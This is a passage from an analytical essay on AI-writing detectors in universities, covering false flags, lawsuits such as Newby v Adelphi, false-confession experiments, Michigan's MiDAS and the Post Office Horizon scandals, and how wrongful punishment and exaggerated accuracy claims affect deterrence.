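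A student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if each essay has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. At 0.1% per essay, the chance is 4%. But the errors may not be independent. If something in a student's style sets off the detector, it will probably do so again. Fewer honest students are then accused, but those who are will tend to be accused more than once. A panel that treated a second flag as confirmation of the first would be most confident of cheating among the honest students whose style sets off the detector.

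## What happens to innocent people who are accused

How much a wrong flag harms an honest student depends on how people respond to it. If the instructor asks about the essay, looks at some drafts and drops the matter, the student loses an afternoon. The harm is far greater if a panel trusts the detector so much that it looks no further, or expects the student to prove the software wrong. Some students will then give in and admit to something they didn't do. An exaggerated accuracy claim makes all of this more likely, though a badly run procedure can cause much of the harm by itself.

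### A score of 100% at Adelphi

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university in Garden City, New York, in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for students with disabilities. According to the judge, Marber, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Newby handed in a history essay on 7 November after working on it with a Bridges tutor, and his professor gave it zero. The professor then asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can both correct and generate text. The professor reported that Newby admitted using it, but Newby says he told the professor that a tutor had helped with his grammar.

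The professor filed a misconduct report the same day. Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%, and according to Newsday, the professor also thought the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. A Turnitin score of 100% means the software attributes the whole text to AI, not that there is a 100% chance AI wrote it. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance for universities from the law firm Steptoe, describes detectors' percentages in general as likelihoods.

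Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Newby sent these results to Adelphi's academic integrity officer along with his denial. On 3 December the officer replied that the professor "has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The professor emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to appeal. Newby did, and the officer rejected the appeal two days later, writing that the faculty who had reviewed the report thought its evidence was good enough.

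The professor expected the office to judge the case, but the office treated his report as the judgement. The argument for overstating depends on staff checking every flag before the institution punishes anyone. Several people at Adelphi handled this flag, and each could assume someone else had checked it.

The professor had recommended only a three-hour course, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. If something in Newby's style had set off Turnitin once, it could do so again. His mother told Newsday that the family had "no choice" but to sue and had spent six figures on legal costs.

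They won on 28 January 2026 in the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a state trial court that some reports wrongly called federal. Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. In her view, the professor's email undermined his own accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, which its code of conduct promised him. The officer who issued the finding had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors and had also decided the appeal, which made the appeal meaningless. Newby had also asked for his tuition and costs, but Marber did not award them in her order.

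Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI, or how accurate Turnitin is. Adelphi had told the court that the software was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", as Newsday reported while the case was pending. It also said that the professor had relied on ten years of grading and on the essay's content.

How much the two results that the officer ignored should have mattered depends on the detectors and how the student chose them. In the earlier example, a flag from a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% put the odds of cheating at 20 to 1. If two equally accurate detectors that make independent mistakes both clear the essay, the odds drop to about 0.8 to 1, and a panel that needs cheating to be more likely than not should clear the student. But if those two detectors each miss half of all AI writing, the odds are still about 5 to 1. The results would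 also be weaker evidence if the student had tried ten detectors and submitted only the two best results. The officer therefore had good reasons to question the results, but no good reason to ignore them.

### Yale and Michigan

Two other students are still suing, and most of what follows about their treatment is allegation.

In spring 2024, Thierry Rignol, a French businessman in Yale's executive MBA program, took a four-hour exam that banned AI tools and the internet. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a teaching assistant flagged only his exam out of 72, partly because of its length. It was 30 pages long, while most were closer to 20, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. A professor then ran some of his answers through GPTZero, which rated several as probably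 AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answer to the same question.

Yale first suspended Rignol for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. Yale says it asked him repeatedly in August for the Word file behind the PDF he had handed in. Rignol had used Apple Pages, and the confusion lasted until his hearing in November. He sent the Pages file about an hour after the hearing but said he couldn't return that day with his laptop. The committee suspended him for a year that evening. Later that month it found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

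Yale Daily News reports that Rignol alleges in his complaint that a dean tried several times to make him confess falsely and suggested he could lose his student visa and be deported. He didn't have a student visa. He also alleges that Yale discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker. To show that GPTZero makes mistakes, he gave the committee scans in which the tool had rated papers by Yale scholars, including a former university president, as probably AI-generated. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025) lists claims for breach of contract, discrimination, retaliation and emotional distress.

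No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May 2025 the judge refused to let Rignol return and graduate with his class, because he hadn't shown that waiting would do him irreparable harm. *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (Steele, 2025) reports that the judge later paused the exchange of evidence while she considered dismissing the case. By August 2026 Rignol was on his third amended complaint, and no trial was imminent. At one hearing a judge asked why a cooperative professional wouldn't have just answered that he had used Pages. By not giving that answer, Rignol may have made an innocent explanation harder to believe, even if GPTZero was wrong about the exam.

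In the Michigan suit, the disputed evidence came from a chatbot, not a detector. According to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, a student suing as Jane Doe says her instructor gave an AI her own outline and his feedback on her work, then treated the similarity between its text and hers as proof that she had cheated. If he did, the comparison was almost no evidence of cheating, because a chatbot working from her outline would produce something similar whether or not she had used one. Doe also says that her formal tone and meticulous structure are connected with her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders.

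The university found against her in December 2025, put her on probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued in February 2026 under disability law and the constitutional right to a fair procedure. She says that her appeal has stalled while another office looks into her discrimination complaint, and that the instructor who accused her would grade any essays she resubmits. The university doesn't comment on pending cases.

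On 28 July 2026 a federal judge refused to let Doe sue under a pseudonym, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Rignol had lost the same argument in the Yale case. Federal courts usually require students challenging university discipline to use their own names, so suing usually puts a student's name beside the accusation in a public record. That may deter students who would win, and the cases that reach a judge probably come from unusually determined or well-off families.

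### What courts leave to universities

New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and Newby won on that test. The University of Minnesota, a public university, expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam, and he lost a constitutional claim. Steptoe reports that the federal court dismissed his complaint in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice of the charges, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) notes that a state appeals court also upheld the expulsion.

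Minnesota gave its student a proper hearing, which separates the two cases more clearly than the use of a detector does. Steptoe contrasts them partly as a loss for a university that used a detector and a win for one that relied on a professor's judgement, but GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists GPTZero among the evidence in the Minnesota case too.

Both law firms nevertheless tell universities not to treat a score as conclusive, and Steptoe adds that they should let students challenge the detector's reliability. This is sensible legal advice, but Sever says courts have not yet settled how much a university owes a student it punished because of a faulty detector. A university that gave the student notice, an adviser, a hearing and an appeal would probably satisfy these judges, even if every panel member had been misled into believing that the detector, the main evidence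 in the case, never errs.

A university can also reverse a penalty without a court ruling. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who had received an F over alleged AI use won an appeal.

### Why innocent people confess

An accused student can end the case early by confessing. The psychologists Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin ran three experiments on bluffing, an interrogation tactic that makes innocent people confess. The interrogator claims to have evidence that will soon settle the matter, such as blood that a laboratory has yet to test, which in theory should worry only the guilty.

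In the first experiment, 71 students typed letters on a computer after a warning that the ALT key would crash it. The computer crashed anyway. The experimenter accused each student of hitting the key and asked for a signed confession. She also told some students that a server had recorded every keystroke but that she couldn't open it until she found her professor, who had the password. Of the students who heard this bluff, 87% signed, compared with 27% of those who didn't. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 38 students.

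The third is closer to a university misconduct case, and PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* (2011) describes it briefly. Each student answered some questions with a partner and others alone. In half the sessions the partner, who was working for the researchers, asked for help on a question they were each supposed to answer alone. The experimenter then accused every student of sharing answers and cited the university's honour code. In the bluff version she said a hidden camera had filmed the session, but nobody could retrieve the recording for several hours.

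| Experiment | Students | Confessed without the bluff | Confessed with the bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash, first | Innocent | 27% | 87% |
| Computer crash, second | Innocent | 47% | 74% |
| Shared answers | Innocent | 0% | 50% |
| Shared answers | Guilty | 87% | 93% |

(The 47% may be a slip, since the total number of confessions in that experiment implies 42%.)

Every confession to sharing answers was true without the bluff, but about 35% of confessions would be false with it if half the accused were innocent. The bluff had little room to increase true confessions because 87% of the guilty students confessed without it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well bluffing works on guilty people who resist confessing.

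Most of the innocent students didn't come to doubt themselves. Of those interviewed after the second experiment, 94% were at least somewhat sure they hadn't touched the key. Three quarters of those who confessed after hearing the bluff gave the bluff as a reason. They expected the recording to clear them, so signing seemed a harmless way to get out of an unpleasant scene. The same expectation helped others refuse to sign. In the third experiment, most of the innocent students who refused also mentioned the camera.

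John E. Reid and Associates, a company that trains police interrogators, rejected these results in Reid's *Research Review* (2011). It mainly objects that the experimenter promised students they wouldn't get into trouble if the camera cleared them. A court would throw out a confession that police obtained with such a promise. The company also argues that innocent people deny guilt more firmly in real interrogations, because interrogators say their evidence already proves guilt and an innocent person knows that is impossible.

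Reid is right about the promise, which the experimenter made to students who refused the first request to sign. But the computer-crash experiments included no such promise, and the bluff still led more students to confess. The first of these experiments also tested what Reid says would protect the innocent. In one version, a witness falsely claimed to have seen the student hit the key, and 79% confessed, compared with 27% when the witness had seen nothing. Reid sells interrogation training, so it has an interest in the answer. Its best remaining point is that the students risked little more than course credit and that each group had about 15 students.

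People sometimes confess falsely in real cases too, where they have far more to lose. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 scientific review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, reports that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in an American registry of exonerations had confessed. In homicide cases, the figure was 23%. Nobody knows how many false confessions remain undiscovered, so these figures don't measure how often innocent suspects confess. The review recommends that police stop presenting false evidence and hinting at leniency. Kassin co-wrote both the review and the experimental studies, so the review is not an independent check on them.

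### A lighter penalty for admitting it

Suppose an instructor tells a student that the detector has caught them, and offers a zero on the essay if they admit it or a misconduct hearing if they don't. People in the bluff experiments expected the evidence to clear them later, but this student already knows that the detector's result is against them. The situation would be closer to the experiments if the instructor said that IT staff would check the document's editing history next week. An honest student might then sign a confession to end the conversation, expecting the history to clear them, and later learn that nobody checks it once a student has confessed.

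When an instructor presents an AI flag as near-certain, it resembles false testimony against an innocent student. The instructor may sincerely believe the flag is right, but that doesn't help the student.

The offer can also make confessing a reasonable choice for an innocent person. If a zero costs the student $1,000 and a finding of cheating costs $20,000, confessing is cheaper whenever the student thinks the chance of losing the hearing is above 5%. A student with good drafts, facing a panel that knows the detector's false positive rate, might put that chance at 3% and fight the accusation. If the same student, with the same essay and drafts, has read "98% accurate" on the university's website and assumes the panel believes it, they might put the chance at 40% and confess.

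Nobody in these experiments faced an AI detector, and a student has more to lose than course credit, which should make them slower to sign a confession. But Reid's complaint about the third experiment, that a promise of no trouble makes a confession worthless, also applies to the instructor's offer. The instructor promises little trouble, so by the same reasoning a panel should at least doubt the confession.

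Rignol similarly argued to the court that the threat of a year's suspension for not being forthcoming encourages students to confess falsely. A retired professor who once served on the committee told Yale Daily News that, as he remembered it, the committee favoured people who "put everything before the committee". Rewarding candour is reasonable if the committee can tell an honest admission from a false confession. An innocent student who denies cheating may look uncooperative to people who already trust the detector.

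False admissions also give a university an honest reason to overestimate its detector's accuracy. In the earlier example where AI wrote 2% of the essays, 38% of the flags were wrong. If half of the wrongly flagged students confessed, the university's records would show at most 19% of the flags as wrong. An instructor can avoid some false admissions by asking how the student wrote the essay before mentioning a score or a penalty.

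### When the flag is the finding

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency almost entirely automated its fraud checks with a computer system called MiDAS. The system compared claims for unemployment benefits with employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could make a finding of fraud with no human involved.

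The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds. People often learned they had been accused only when the state took the money.

The agency later reviewed its own findings.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
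|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had found that 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. The table also doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of case. Even 44% is a very poor error rate for a process that involves staff. Those who see a case only after software has flagged it as fraud may do little more than agree.

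The agency refunded about $21 million, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. By then some of the accused had waited nearly nine years.

MiDAS treated people who didn't respond as guilty. Similarly, the Barking and Dagenham benefits office cancelled the claims of people who didn't ring back, and Adelphi held Newby responsible unless he contested the claim again. This default saves staff time and does little harm if nearly all flags are right, so whoever sets it needs to know what share of flags are wrong. Michigan penalised tens of thousands of people before it measured that share.

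### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office is one of the worst examples of an institution standing by its software. From 1999 it used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted over 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had brought most of those cases.

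The Post Office insisted throughout that Horizon was robust, and told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with it. This was hard to challenge because, from 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

Jo Hamilton ran a village shop in Hampshire with a Post Office counter. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, then agreed to drop the theft charge if she pleaded guilty to false accounting, repaid the money and didn't blame Horizon, its accounting software. Villagers helped her raise the money. She had stolen nothing, but she pleaded guilty because she feared prison, and her plea then counted as another case in which Horizon had been right.

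In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Hamilton and 38 others in April 2021, and legislation cleared hundreds more in 2024.

Horizon was not AI, and it wasn't built to detect fraud. The Post Office exaggerated its reliability to defend a system on which its whole business depended, not to deter theft, so the case can't show what a deliberate bluff would do. But whatever the Post Office's motive, the subpostmasters had to show that a system the court assumed was working had failed. Each conviction also gave the Post Office more to lose by admitting a bug, since a single one could put all the earlier convictions in doubt. A university that has expelled students because of a detector's results has the same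 reason, on a much smaller scale, to keep calling the detector accurate.

### People nobody accuses

Fear of being flagged also burdens honest people who never are. Doug Austin, who writes eDiscovery Today, ran one of his own blog posts through a detector, which gave a 92% likelihood that AI had written it. He could ignore the result, but a student who gets the same one the night before a deadline will probably start rewriting.

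Sever advises universities to weigh a flag against drafts, revision histories and a conversation with the student. That protects students who have such evidence and gives everyone else a reason to start collecting it. Some of it takes little effort to collect, because many word processors save earlier versions automatically. Filming the screen while writing takes more effort, and a student who prefers to write by hand or on an old laptop has to change how they work.

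If 20,000 honest students each spend ten minutes protecting themselves against false accusations on each of ten essays a year, they spend about 33,000 hours in total. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the university would wrongly flag about 200 of those essays. The students would therefore spend more than 160 hours on precautions for every wrong flag, probably more than most wrongly flagged students would spend defending themselves.

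Students' precautions depend on how likely they think a wrong flag is, whatever the real rate. Moorhouse and Jia point out that false positives circulate widely on social media, including one in which a detector labeled the US Declaration of Independence as AI-written. A student who has seen such posts, and whose university says only that its detector is highly accurate, has good reason to think that a flag is quite likely and would be hard to contest. If the university published a low false positive rate and the test behind it, that student would have a reason to relax, though a rate of 1% might not be low enough.

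A student who rewrites an essay to lower its AI-detection score may have to undo good writing habits. In Doe's account, her essays drew suspicion because of their formal tone, careful structure and consistent style, all of which most writing courses try to teach.

Students who check an essay's AI score before handing it in can end up accused of plagiarism, even if they only wanted reassurance. The sellers who run essays through a university's own detector promise that the system won't keep a copy, but Moorhouse and Jia say the sellers can't guarantee this. Customer complaints suggest that the system sometimes does keep one. When the student then hands in the essay, the plagiarism software finds a perfect match with the stored copy.

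## Whether false accusations and exposed bluffs weaken deterrence

The simple deterrence rule left out the effect of false accusations. If a university sometimes punishes students who wrote every word themselves, being honest protects students less from punishment, so they have less reason to give up the time a chatbot would save.

### Adding wrongful punishment to the rule

Suppose an institution punishes a cheat with chance p and an honest person with chance q. On average, someone who cheats ends up with the gain minus p × penalty, and someone who stays honest loses q × penalty. Honesty is the better choice only if

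(p − q) × penalty > gain

The economist Ivan Png published this result in 1986. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) explains that it implies punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. Raising the chance that an innocent person is punished (q) by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the chance that a guilty person is punished (p) by one point.

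As in the simple rule, people act on what they believe their chances of punishment are. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the gain from cheating is 4.

| What people believe | p | q | (p − q) × penalty | Deters a gain of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university's exaggerated claim | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| The truth | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5.5 | Yes |
| The worst, after a scandal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | No |

The bluff gained nothing here, since the truth would have deterred the same person, and when it was exposed the university lost deterrence it would have kept by being candid. This result depends on the beliefs in the last row, which are assumed rather than measured. In that row, people think the detector is worse than it is. If they learned the truth and believed it, exposure would only bring the university back to 5.5. A bluff leaves the university worse off than candour only if people who feel deceived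 also stop believing accurate figures.

A bluff deters some people whom the truth would not, those who would gain between 5.5 and 9. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the exaggerated claim deters 90% of people, the truth deters 55%, and what people believe after the scandal deters 20%. Compared with telling the truth, the university deters 35 percentage points more people while the bluff lasts and 35 points fewer afterwards. To break even, the bluff has to last as long as the distrust that follows.

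The real q is often tiny. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and the university finds the student guilty in 5% of those cases, q is 0.05%. The student who would gain $200 and lose $2,000 then stays honest if p is above 10.05%, instead of 10%. But if that student has read about cases like the one at Adelphi and thinks q is 5%, p has to be above 15%. False accusations therefore probably weaken deterrence mostly through what people hear about them.

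The rule is also a poor guide to fairness, because it counts a wrongful finding only as lost deterrence. Suppose the university in the table accuses students more readily, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 and q from 0.05 to 0.1. It would punish twice as many honest students, but the deterrent would rise from 5.5 to 6.

Wrongful findings may even help deterrence as long as nobody recognises them as wrong. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) attributes this argument to Isaac Ehrlich (1982). People who think an innocent person was correctly convicted will believe that the authorities catch more offenders than they do. Similarly, classmates who believe that an expelled student cheated will raise their estimate of p. If a court later clears the student, the university loses an apparent success and also has a known mistake on its record.

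A scandal can also make the penalty milder. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that a criminal record means less when courts often convict innocent people. Similarly, an employer who has read about faulty detectors may overlook a misconduct finding on a transcript, whether or not the student cheated. If that reduces the penalty from 10 to 7, the expected penalty under the true figures in the table is 0.55 × 7 = 3.85, which is too low to deter someone who would gain 4 by cheating.

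### Punishing the wrong person

Not everyone accepts that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. Lando's 2004 working paper illustrates both with speeding: a careful driver is fined because a camera measured the speed wrongly, or one driver is fined for another's speeding because the police misread a number plate.

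Lando accepts Png's rule for the faulty camera, at least when drivers can choose only between speeding and not speeding. But a driver can be fined because of a misread plate whether or not they speed themselves. That risk makes both options worse by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

Garoupa and Rizzolli answer with a numerical example. Offenders face a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so the law deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from an offence. If innocent people have a 10% chance of the same fine, honesty costs them $5 on average and the threshold falls to $20. If the guilty also face that 10% risk, for other people's offences, the threshold returns to $25, as Lando says. But when a court convicts the wrong person, the actual offender goes free. In the example, this cuts an offender's chance of a fine for their own offence from 50% to 40%, which lowers the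 threshold to $20 again.

Lando had considered a version of this reply in which police stop investigating once a court convicts someone. On assumptions chosen to make the effect large, stopping the investigation changed the chance of punishment by only about three percentage points. So the two sides disagree mainly about how large the effect is.

The dispute matters less for detectors, because a wrong flag on a student's own essay is a mistake about what the student did, not about the student's identity. A student who cheats on an essay can't also be wrongly flagged for it, since any flag on that essay would be right. The same goes for a claimant whose genuine loss looks suspicious. Institutions do make identity mistakes, for example when one student copies from another and the university punishes the one who wrote the essay, but that isn't the usual complaint about AI detectors.

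Lando also thinks the risk of wrongful conviction is usually too small to matter, since many people share the risk of conviction for any one crime. Honest writers checked by a detector don't share the risk in this way, because a false positive rate of 1% applies to every honest essay it checks.

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, extend the criticism to mistakes about the act. One reason, given in their 2015 working paper of the same title, is that people who obey the law are less likely to face a court at all, because there may be nothing to try if nobody has been harmed. This objection is good where investigators wait for a complaint, but weak where software scans everyone, including students who wrote their essays honestly.

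Lando has a better point about choices that are a matter of degree, such as how fast to drive. A driver who distrusts the camera may drive well below the limit, so errors can make people more cautious than the law requires. A student who fears a wrong flag might likewise give up a grammar checker that the course allows. But slowing down reliably lowers the speed the camera measures, while a student who already writes every word can't become more honest and can only change their style.

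### Theft and fines in the laboratory

Wrongful punishments are very hard to count outside a laboratory, and even harder to vary. Rizzolli and Stanca varied them in a laboratory game with 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student had some money, usually €10, and decided whether to steal €10 from a stranger in the room. The fine was €10, and thieves who were fined kept the stolen money. The economists told everyone the exact chances of a fine for thieves and for honest people.

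In the first study, 48 students made the choice under every set of chances. In the second, 144 students each made the choice once. The table leaves out the versions with other starting sums.

| Chance that a thief pays the fine | Chance that an honest person pays it | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 29.2% | – |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 50% | 86.5% | 91.7% |
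| 75% | 25% | 77.1% | – |

The last three rows all have the same p − q, so under Png's rule deterrence should be equal in all three. The differences in theft among them are small compared with the jump from the first row. Fining half of the honest people led to at least as much theft as letting half of the thieves off.

In the second study it led to clearly more theft. The economists explain this by how much €10 matters to someone who might leave with nothing. In the third row, stealing was the safe choice because it guaranteed a student €10, while staying honest gave an even chance of €10 or nothing. When the economists changed the starting sums to remove this difference, the gap between the two kinds of error disappeared. They found no sign that resentment at wrongful punishment made people steal more.

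This is good evidence that people notice when honesty stops protecting them from punishment, but the game made theft unusually attractive. The fine only cancelled the theft, so a student could never end up worse off by stealing than by staying honest, as someone who risks $2,000 to gain $200 can. Few detectors get anything like a quarter of honest people punished, and the players didn't have to guess the chances of punishment from rumours.

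Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested smaller temptations and a range of fines on 390 economics students in Copenhagen. In groups of five, each student received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot paid 0.3 points to every member, so contributions benefited the group, but each student did better by keeping their own points. The economists then fined students for each point they kept. When the heavier fine was applied without errors, students contributed 17.3 points on average, nearly four times as many as without fines.

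In the next round, the fines went wrong in a quarter or a half of cases. Each student chose once knowing that even full contributors might have to pay, and once knowing that people who kept everything might escape. Contributions fell by between 23% and 42%, and on the whole the two kinds of error did equal damage. (The economists didn't repeat the error-free round with another group, so a little of the fall may have come from repetition.)

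Even a 42% fall from 17.3 points would leave about 10, roughly twice what people gave without fines, so the faulty fines still got people to cooperate. But fines took points from everyone who paid them, and in nearly every version the students earned less than they had in the first round without any fines. A university that measured only how much cheating its detector prevents would miss this kind of loss.

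Other experiments let the players punish each other. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni's *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* studied this with players who couldn't be sure what the others had contributed. According to Markussen and colleagues, this study and two similar ones found that such doubt significantly reduced contributions and often left players worse off than if punishment had been impossible.

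Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, cites his earlier finding that wrongful convictions harm deterrence. He also found that Americans whom courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts, perhaps because judges are more lenient when they have doubts. If panels also punish innocent people more lightly, honest people lose less than the rule assumes. With p at 0.3, q at 0.1, and a penalty of 10 for cheats and 5 for the innocent, the post-scandal deterrent is 2.5 instead of 2, which is still too weak to deter cheating that gains 4.

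### What people learn from getting away with it

A bluff can fail even without a scandal, because people who cheat and hear nothing have reason to doubt the detector. The best evidence on how people learn from getting away with something comes from young people with serious criminal records. In the Pathways to Desistance study, researchers repeatedly interviewed 1,354 of them in Philadelphia and Phoenix over seven years, asking, among other things, about their crimes and how likely they thought arrest was.

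Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found that people who committed one crime and were arrested raised their estimate of the chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with those who got away with it. More experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, add that offenders lowered their estimates when they got away with crimes. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found a similar pattern among high-risk young people in Denver, who combined their existing beliefs with their own experience of crime and arrest.

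If students learn in this way, a bluff stops working first on the people it is meant to deter. A student who cheats every month without being caught keeps getting evidence against the university's claim, while a student who never cheats can believe it until graduation.

A bold claim should also lose its deterrent effect faster than a modest one. Suppose a student is 90% sure that the university's figure is right, but sees a 10% chance that the detector gets only 30% of cheats punished. The table shows how likely the student should think punishment is, by the ordinary rules of probability, after each time they get away with cheating.

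| Times the student has got away with it | University claims 90% | University truthfully says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 57% |
| Once | 64% | 55% |
| Twice | 39% | 52% |
| Three times | 32% | 49% |

If the university really caught 90% of cheating, only one cheat in a hundred would escape twice in a row, so a student who does soon stops believing the claim. At the truthful figure of 60%, 16 in a hundred would escape twice, and the student can put it down to luck. A student who would gain 4 by cheating and lose 10 if punished stays honest only while they think cheating raises their chance of punishment by more than 40 percentage points. After two escapes, the bluff no longer deters this student, even if they still think the university never punishes innocent people. The truthful figure still does, because subtracting a published 5% risk of wrongful punishment leaves 55 points.

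Real people may revise their beliefs much more slowly. An arrest is far more dramatic than getting a graded essay back, yet it moved the young offenders' estimates by only about 6%. A bluff might therefore keep working for a student's whole degree. But students also hear how their friends got on, so they can learn from many essays at once.

Beliefs about the risk of being caught can also spread from one kind of offence to another. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime made offenders expect more risk in crimes committed for money too. If distrust spreads the same way, a discredited AI detector could also make students less afraid of plagiarism software.

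A university might try to make up for lost credibility with a harsher penalty. With the post-scandal beliefs in the first table, it would have to raise the penalty from 10 to over 20 to deter a gain of 4. That would also more than double what each wrongly punished student loses. The harsher penalty might not work very well. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) compared similar offenders from the Pathways study and found that those sent to an institution reoffended about as much as those on probation. Longer stays made no difference. These offenders had already been punished, so the findings are only indirect evidence about threats.

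### Why some empty threats last

The threat of an audit can keep deterring people after the audits stop. *Ambiguity on Audits and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (Dai, Hogarth and Villeval, 2014) tested this with 210 students in Lyon, who played a 50-round game in which groups of three contributed to a common pot. In an audit, anyone who had given less than the average of the other two members paid a fine. The students knew only that audits might happen. After round 22, the researchers stopped all audits without telling them.

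| Audits in the first 22 rounds | Fine | Average contribution, rounds 1–22 | Average contribution, rounds 23–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | Standard | 15.3 of 20 | 8.2 |
| Seven, at irregular times | Triple | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Seven, at irregular times | Standard | 11.7 | 8.4 |

Students who had seen an audit in every round noticed almost at once that the audits had stopped, but students who had seen them irregularly couldn't tell the end of auditing from an ordinary gap. In the final round, after 27 rounds without an audit, students in the triple-fine group still put the chance of an audit at 34% on average.

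But the size of the fine also mattered. The group with irregular audits and the standard fine ended with nearly the same belief about the chance of an audit, 32%, and gave much less. By the researchers' calculation, contributing left people better off financially if the chance of an audit was above 13% with the triple fine, and above 40% with the standard one. A threat that seems unlikely to be carried out can therefore keep deterring people for a long time if the penalty is high compared with the gain. This may apply to a student who would risk expulsion to save an evening's work.

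This helps explain how the BBC's detector vans could remain a familiar threat for decades despite public doubt about them. Hardly anyone expects to meet a van on a given day, so not meeting one doesn't show that the threat is empty. Most people never test it, and some people really are visited and prosecuted. The vans are a serious counterexample to the idea that empty or nearly empty threats soon stop working. But people remember them because they lasted, and a famous threat doesn't necessarily deter many people. In Uruguay, even a truthful letter about audits lost more than half its effect by the second year.

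Honest people can expose an exaggerated claim about a detector's accuracy more easily than one about the vans. An honest household that sees a van patrol its street learns nothing about whether the van's equipment works, but a student whose honest essay is flagged knows that the detector is wrong. If a university checks 20,000 honest essays a term and wrongly flags 1% of them, there will be about 200 such cases a term. One wrong flag doesn't refute "98% accurate", but 200 students with the same story can make it hard to believe, and a few of them may go to court or to a newspaper. A university that exaggerated only how many essays it checks would be harder to expose, because a student can't tell from a wrong flag how many other essays were checked.
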